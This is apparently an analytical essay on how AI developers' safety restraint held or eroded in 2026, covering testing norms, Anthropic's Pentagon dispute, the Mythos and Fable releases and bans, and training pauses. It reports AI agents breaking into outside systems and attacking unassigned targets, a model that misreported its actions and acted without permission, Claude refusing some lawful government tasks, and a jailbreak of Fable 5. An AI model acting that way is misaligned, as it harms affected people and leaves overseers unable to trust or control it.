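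The norm can also weaken without anyone breaking it. Outsiders see when a model comes out but not how long its developer tested it. If each developer believes its rivals test for a quarter less time than they do, and matches that figure, all three will cut their testing from 12 weeks to nine, then to just under seven, then to about five. Joliot-Curie similarly underestimated the Americans' restraint.

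Real developers respond less mechanically to rivals. The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind permit the company to relax its safeguards but do not require it to. Companies may also copy the most careful rival, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he admits that commercial competition also drives a very real race to the bottom. Still, Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better precautions would encourage a race to the top if other companies adopted it.

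### Clauses that slow the spread

Small changes to the matching policy alter the outcome a good deal. Each row of this table assumes that A and B follow the policy described. In the middle column C lapses once and then follows it too, and in the last column C keeps its tests at four weeks for good:

| Policy | C lapses once | C stays at 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Match the least careful rival | All end at 4 weeks | A and B fall to 4 at the third release |
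| Match only after two confirmed breaches in a row | All are back at 12 by the third release | A and B fall to 4 at the fourth release |
| Match, but never test for less than 8 weeks | All end at 8 weeks | A and B stay at 8 |
| Test for one week more than the least careful rival, up to 12 | A and B fall to 5, then all climb back to 12 by the tenth release | A and B stay at 5 |

Requiring proof of the breach works well against lapses and false alarms because a single bad release no longer sets off a reaction. If a rival is permanently careless, the requirement only delays the reaction. It also depends on having some way to check. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could verify a company's practices "at the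 level of nuts and bolts". Evaluators who could confirm that a rival was still testing properly, which is the kind of evidence Joliot-Curie lacked, would be as useful as ones who caught it cheating.

Of these policies, only a fixed minimum limits the damage from a permanently careless rival to a level chosen in advance. OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" resembles the last row of the table. It helps the industry recover from a lapse, because somebody always tests a little longer than the worst performer, but if that performer keeps getting worse, OpenAI's minimum can fall too. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully should limit the fall, though the company itself judges whether the condition is met. Anthropic has a firmer minimum for one danger. It commits to maintaining or improving its current protections against people with basic scientific training who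 want to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It says it cannot, on its own, guarantee any level of safety for AI that automates research.

The table omits public notice because its effect depends on how people respond. If A announces that it will shorten its tests because C did, B learns that two developers have now left the norm, and may follow sooner. But an announcement also gives C a chance to show that A is mistaken, and gives employees, customers and governments a chance to object to both. It presents the change as an override of the norm rather than a sign of its erosion. If A says nothing, the others may discover the shorter tests themselves and conclude that nobody cares about the norm any more. Notice is most useful before the change takes effect, which is when OpenAI's clause calls for it. Anthropic must explain such reasoning in its published risk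 reports, which come out every three to six months and may leave out sensitive details. Google DeepMind's passage on marginal risk does not require the company to announce that it has relied on the passage, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework as a whole rests on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

A pledge that takes effect only if every rival joins does the least to slow the spread of dangerous AI, since a single holdout keeps it from binding anyone. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge had those terms, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes it as one "that never has to be kept".

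Developers could avoid much of this by agreeing on the same minimum, but American competition law makes that legally risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for shared thresholds that every leading developer would have to prove it could pass safely, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. Until a government sets or permits such a standard, each developer can only choose its own minimum and accept the disadvantage when a rival goes below it.

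## Disputes between AI restraint and national defence in 2026

A developer that holds back faces pressure from more than its competitors. Three times in 2026, Anthropic's restraint conflicted with claims of national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use its models without the company's limits, defenders needed a hacking model it was withholding, and the Commerce Department restricted two models Anthropic had just released.

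### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those against the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

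Amodei gave a specific reason for each limit, and neither was a general objection to war. He argued that today's models are "not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets alone, according to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*. More reliable models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he worried that AI can turn commercially available data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

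The Pentagon argued that these limits conflicted with its duty to defend the country and to give its forces tools that work when they need them. Its officials also called the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. That argument is weaker than it looks because much of the surveillance Amodei described is legal, since it relies on data that anyone can buy, and the department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons.

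The Pentagon had a better argument about reliability. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes court records in which Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Officials argued that Anthropic's openly stated restrictions left commanders unsure whether Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They did not accuse the company of secretly tampering with the model. A commander cannot renegotiate a contract in the middle of an operation if Claude refuses a task. Somebody also has to decide the borderline cases, and voters can remove a government, but not a supplier, if they dislike its decisions.

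Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, so weapons makers that supply the military could not use Claude for their main work. If that is accurate, the restrictions reached well into ordinary military business. But his description is much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition.

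These arguments justify the Pentagon buying from another supplier, but they are less convincing as reasons for its next step, which was to stop other companies from using Claude in their military work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal decision was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in military work, but they could still use it elsewhere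 (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
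| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First order | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that in August Lin ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation.

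The Washington judges gave the national defence claim more weight from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation because Anthropic's likely losses were mainly financial, while the Pentagon was buying technology during an active war. In September the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended.

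The evidence behind that fear was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The judges relied on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. They also cited Claude's refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

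On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former officials from both parties agreed, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI, according to Foretek (2026) in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The administration asked the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had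 reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case.

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two principles, which the department already recognised in law and policy. After criticism, Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. The main difference was who would decide what the limits meant, since Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions while OpenAI tied its limits largely to government rules.

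Employees were less accommodating. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the same demands. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a court brief, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over its agreement. Many people in the industry plainly thought developers should keep the two limits, though the companies gave them little reason to expect that other developers would.

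Anthropic lost its military business, which included a contract worth up to $200 million. Its executives told the court that the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost sales and damage to its reputation, according to CGTN (2026). The company made that estimate while it was suing, and its record share sale in November suggests that investors did not find the loss crippling. The dispute also burdened the Pentagon, which had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed and by September was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks, as Vincent (2026) describes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This wartime use makes it harder to believe that Claude was too risky to use at all, but a military that depends on a model in wartime has good reason to worry about its supplier's conditions.

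### Google's pledge against AI weapons

Google gave up a broader limit without facing an ultimatum. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

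Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". This was a mild form of the adversary argument. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but did not rule out any particular use.

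Human-rights organisations and some employees objected when Google removed the pledge, though no protest on the scale of 2018 followed. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Removing the pledge therefore did Google little harm and gave it access to a new market.

Hassabis and Manyika replaced a fixed prohibition with a general judgement about benefits and risks. They did not describe an emergency that required one exception, or promise to restore the rule later, so the change looks more like erosion than an override. It gave Google more room to interpret its principles, whereas Anthropic's remaining limits still specified exactly what the Pentagon could not do.

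### Choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview

The second conflict was over the norm that a developer should withhold a dangerous model until safeguards against misuse are ready. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mint reported that one had gone undetected for 27 years. Anyone with the model could use such flaws to break into computers.

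But software makers could also use the model to repair these flaws. Withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws in place until a less careful developer or a hostile state built something similar. The duty to equip defenders therefore conflicted with the norm against releasing dangerous AI.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. The arrangement relies on the fact that a software maker has to write the repair for a flaw only once, even though an attacker can exploit that flaw on every computer running the program. A few well-chosen partners can therefore protect many people who never use the model, provided those people install the updates.

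The scheme also suited Anthropic commercially. The company offered to cover the first $100 million of the costs, but planned to eventually charge participants five times the price of its previous model. *Reason* called the project a cartel because large companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller ones, but said informal coordination might still be the best option for a time.

The most serious objection is that most defenders were left out. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* identifies open-source projects, small businesses, water systems and electric utilities as fragile and in need of help. A repair by Microsoft does not fix a water company's old control software, which perhaps nobody is checking. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, calls Glasswing a strong start but argues that as many defenders as possible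 should have such tools, even if some attackers gain access too. He estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's, which leaves little time to repair everything.

Many defenders could not have afforded to use Mythos in any case. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had spent about a million dollars running Mythos over its code. In Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he also argued that in 2025 publicly available models had already overtaken most human experts at finding bugs. If so, withholding Mythos denied both attackers and ordinary defenders less than Anthropic's announcement implied.

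Wider access also adds risk, because each new member could misuse the model or let someone steal it. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the scheme started with 12 launch partners and then added about 40 American software companies, followed by 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and later about 50 more, for a total of roughly 213 if the lists did not overlap. If, for illustration, each organisation independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1.2% with 12 members and 19% with 213.

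The growing list alarmed the US government. Officials had approved the 111 organisations, but Anthropic told them about the last group only after adding it. Officials suspected one member, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, by early June the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls, and the dispute had damaged the trust that selective access depended on.

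Even within the government, the duty to defend could support conflicting policies. Mint observed that America's own hackers hoard undiscovered flaws to use against adversaries, so a successful repair programme could make some of the country's cyberweapons useless. The Pentagon treated Mythos separately from its dispute over Claude. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and patching vulnerabilities.

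Full restraint on public release ended after nine weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5 but had strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing partners.

### The June ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The release norm permitted the release of Fable 5 if its safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic believed they were. It had tested them for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and outside specialists, and no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that unlocks many harmful abilities at once. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the US government had approved the release.

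Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and, at their suggestion, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials had tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model voluntarily.

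Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use them. In this case, the government's duty to defend the country led it to demand more restraint than the developer was showing.

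The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that no developer could guarantee perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so requiring it of everyone would stop almost all new releases.

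The administration blamed Anthropic for the ban. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and another source said it had dismissed the government's concerns. People close to the company denied this, saying its executives replied within 15 minutes but received no details of the problem. The two sides also disagreed about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business reported that it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, while Stamos said Amazon had only got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write demonstrations of how to exploit them.

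The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. In its own tests, Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the one demonstration that had caused alarm. Independent specialists reached a similar view. In an open letter organised by Stamos, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and researchers eventually asked the government to lift the ban. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". A demonstration of a flaw can help an attacker, but defenders also need one to understand what to repair, so the ban hurt defenders more if attackers could turn to other models.

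The government still had reason to be concerned. Officials who learn that someone has bypassed a powerful model's safeguards cannot know within a day how far the bypass goes. A short pause while they find out may be reasonable, particularly since a hostile intelligence service would not report what it discovered. The order became harder to defend the longer it lasted. It also took Mythos 5 away from the American organisations that were using it to repair critical software, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5.

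Critics objected to the lack of a clear standard as much as to the ban itself. Stamos said that if an airliner were grounded, Boeing would know which rule it had broken and how to get the aircraft flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department how it distinguished between advanced models. The quarrel over military use also raised suspicions about the motive for the ban. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that governments can use safety controls to discipline companies that do not comply. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied any connection between the ban and the quarrel, according to Tom's Hardware.

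On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after Anthropic disabled it. Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other partners.

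Anthropic made several concessions. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is. The scale would account for whether weaker models can already do the same thing, which was the central issue in June.

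The ban also affected Anthropic's customers, who lost the models without warning. Ferren reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American AI. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### Which norms held, bent or changed

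Anthropic kept its two limits on military use under severe pressure, but it had already given up its other restrictions. The two limits also fit Bicchieri's definition of a social norm poorly. Anthropic kept them after OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its conduct did not depend on expecting rivals to do the same. A moral conviction or a judgement about its own technology explains that conduct better. Across the industry, any norm against military uses of this kind was weak. Google had already dropped its prohibition, and OpenAI had largely redefined the limits as compliance with existing law. The employees' protests show that they still disapproved of such uses, but they did not stop either company.

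With Mythos Preview, the norm against releasing dangerous models came to mean "release only to people who will use it for defence", and with Fable 5 it came to mean "release with strong safeguards". The norm kept its force because both of these accepted exceptions still restricted the dangerous capability. They also shifted the dispute from whether a model was too dangerous to who was trustworthy and how strong its safeguards had to be.

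The June ban changed who answered those questions. Anthropic and the government both accepted that a dangerous model needs adequate safeguards. But the company resisted an informal request to withdraw Fable 5, then obeyed a legal order within hours. Its withdrawal is therefore evidence that the law, rather than the norm, constrained it. Later restraint was again partly voluntary, since Anthropic agreed to let officials examine its most capable models before release.

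All these disputes concerned the use or release of models that already existed. Anthropic had trained Mythos before deciding to withhold it, and no official asked the company not to build such a model. The events of 2026 therefore offer no evidence that a norm against developing a dangerous capability could survive a claim of national defence.

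## What keeps restraint in force

Anthropic's disputes with the US government concerned models it had already trained. From August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training, although no law or official required it. How long such restraint lasts depends on the reasons for it. A company that holds back because it fears losing staff may continue after a rival catches up, but one that held back only because it was comfortably ahead probably won't.

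Scholars have studied these reasons most closely in the case of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

### How the nuclear taboo arose

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this record. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, even though its enemies there had none of their own. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) she traced the taboo's origins and found that the American government had at first resisted it. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained to the National Security Council that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others, a distinction he considered false and wanted to break down. President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military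 targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

The pressure came mostly from outside the government. Protest movements grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash. Countries without nuclear weapons condemned them at the United Nations. The Soviet Union, which was behind in nuclear weapons, campaigned against them out of self-interest, but its propaganda still helped to stigmatise them. Some leaders were themselves horrified by the weapons. Each year without use strengthened the expectation that nobody would use them, and arms control treaties reinforced it. The taboo took decades to form, and many of the people who built it had different aims.

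*Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) separates governments' reasons for not using nuclear weapons, which are easy to confuse because they produce the same conduct. A government that holds back because it expects using the weapon to do it more harm than good may use it when that balance changes. One that thinks using it is wrong will hold out longer. A government may also hold back to be counted among the responsible powers. Its restraint then serves as a shibboleth, a word or custom that distinguishes members of a group from outsiders. That reason lasts only while the other powers still care about membership.

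Developing AI is more like building an atomic bomb than dropping one. Leading AI development brings admiration and money, and rivals cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped a training run. Building the bomb also brought prestige, and countries could partly hide the work. Dropping one brings no prestige and cannot be done secretly, which helped the taboo against nuclear use. The lack of similar conditions in AI development is a serious reason to doubt that a taboo would work as well there. The nuclear taboo never stopped countries from building the bomb, and nine now have nuclear weapons. Inspections, alliances and sanctions probably did more than revulsion to keep the number that low.

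### Mechanisms and their weak points

Personal revulsion can sustain restraint without enforcement. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic attacks because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. But people seldom feel revulsion when there are no victims. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into outside computer systems without permission. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the most serious of these incidents was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

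People may also hold back to remain the kind of person they think they are. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI can be built safely. But people who see themselves as unusually careful also have a reason to keep building, so that someone careless does not get there first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

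Stigma can restrain even leaders who feel no revulsion. It restrained Dulles and Eisenhower, who resented it. But stigma depends on an audience whose disapproval hurts. Anthropic's record share sale went ahead within days of a public statement that it was not a safe company, so its investors were evidently not that audience. A good reputation can also reward restraint, but only restraint that people can see.

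AI companies depend on specialists who can easily find work elsewhere. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,000 tech employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives. But such resignations leave a company with staff who are less worried. Pressure from recruits is also uncertain. Amodei says recruits make rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, but Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise whatever they think will show they fit in, which would mislead those rivals about what recruits want.

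Assurance matters to developers who would hold back if they could trust their competitors to do the same. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and tells the others, who also pause related work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. The scheme needs some way to catch a developer that hides a failed test. Amodei would address this by placing outside evaluators inside each company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz finds that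 neither has given them access to everything an employee would see, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

Clear lines make breaches easier to recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a rule allowing some poison gas raises questions about how much, where and when, while "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous". Recursive self-improvement has no such natural boundary. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), describes a spectrum from using AI to write data-filtering code to a model that builds its successor alone. Any line between those extremes will be somewhat arbitrary, and companies already disagree about where it falls.

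Fear of setting a precedent can restrain someone who feels neither revulsion nor shame. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), four scientists advising the Pentagon warned that if America used such weapons in Vietnam, insurgents elsewhere would try to get them too, and that crowded American bases would be better targets than jungle trails. This fear does not restrain a developer convinced that its rivals will build the dangerous capability anyway. Fear of precedent may even discourage restraint, because a company that pauses once will have to explain why it does not pause the next time.

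Turning a norm into law removes the careful company's disadvantage, since its rivals have to comply too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single careless company could endanger the public. But companies may then do only what the law requires. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic already wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, alongside its own policy. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that officials with the power to stop a model might be no more trustworthy than the companies, and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out.

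### OpenAI's training pauses in August

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capability, the highest level in its safety framework, in its forthcoming Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work as a result. On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the evidence about Astra and one of the summer's incidents.

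OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the burdens. Many tasks involving Astra could not resume until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Staff also had to pause suspicious activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm.

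A clear threshold explains much of this restraint. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before the company could continue developing a model at the critical level, and OpenAI had published that rule before it knew which model would reach that level. Ignoring its own test results would have been an obvious breach. OpenAI also acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold.

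Assurance that rivals will also hold back explains less of the restraint. Altman said the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards in response to a careless rival, but in this case OpenAI raised them without waiting for other developers.

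Outsiders could not verify much of this. The Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *急踩刹车* (2026), reported suspicions that the announcement was marketing, or that companies might blame safety when a training run went badly. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was not keeping up with Anthropic. These pressures gave OpenAI a motive to excuse a poor result, but they also made a real delay more costly. Altman limited the immediate damage by saying that new models would still come soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

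### Amodei's first essay and his rivals' endorsements

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *An Alien Mind*, which called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The incidents had also shown that groups of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

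He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Now they had plenty to study, and he thought another year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This argument supports a limited delay for research, whereas a taboo would forbid the activity regardless of what researchers could do with the time.

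The essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. The second would need government support, including an exemption from antitrust law. Infobae correctly objected that letting outsiders watch is not the same as slowing down, but without some way to watch, no company could trust a rival's promise to slow down.

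Altman agreed that the industry should pace its progress and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

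Within days, these men told one another that developers ought to slow down (Bicchieri's "normative expectation"), but they gave one another much less reason to believe that anyone would (her "empirical expectation"). The evaluators could eventually provide that reason, but admitting them did not commit any company to a slower schedule.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) says that OpenAI's separate pause in training its most advanced models did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the company intended to reuse the model as a base for further training.

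In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than its predecessor, for example by misreporting what it had done. It sometimes started tasks without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

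Even without a norm, concern for its reputation and fear of liability could explain why OpenAI scrapped the release. Customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the summer's incidents. The sacrifice was also limited. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that it promised others soon. By 17 November, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was comparing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Anthropic's best model in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

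OpenAI gave up a flagship launch just before its annual developers' conference, where a new model would have drawn the most attention. The decision shows that a developer will reject a finished product because of how it behaves, even when the concern is not that it could help attackers.

### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI's announcement, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators.

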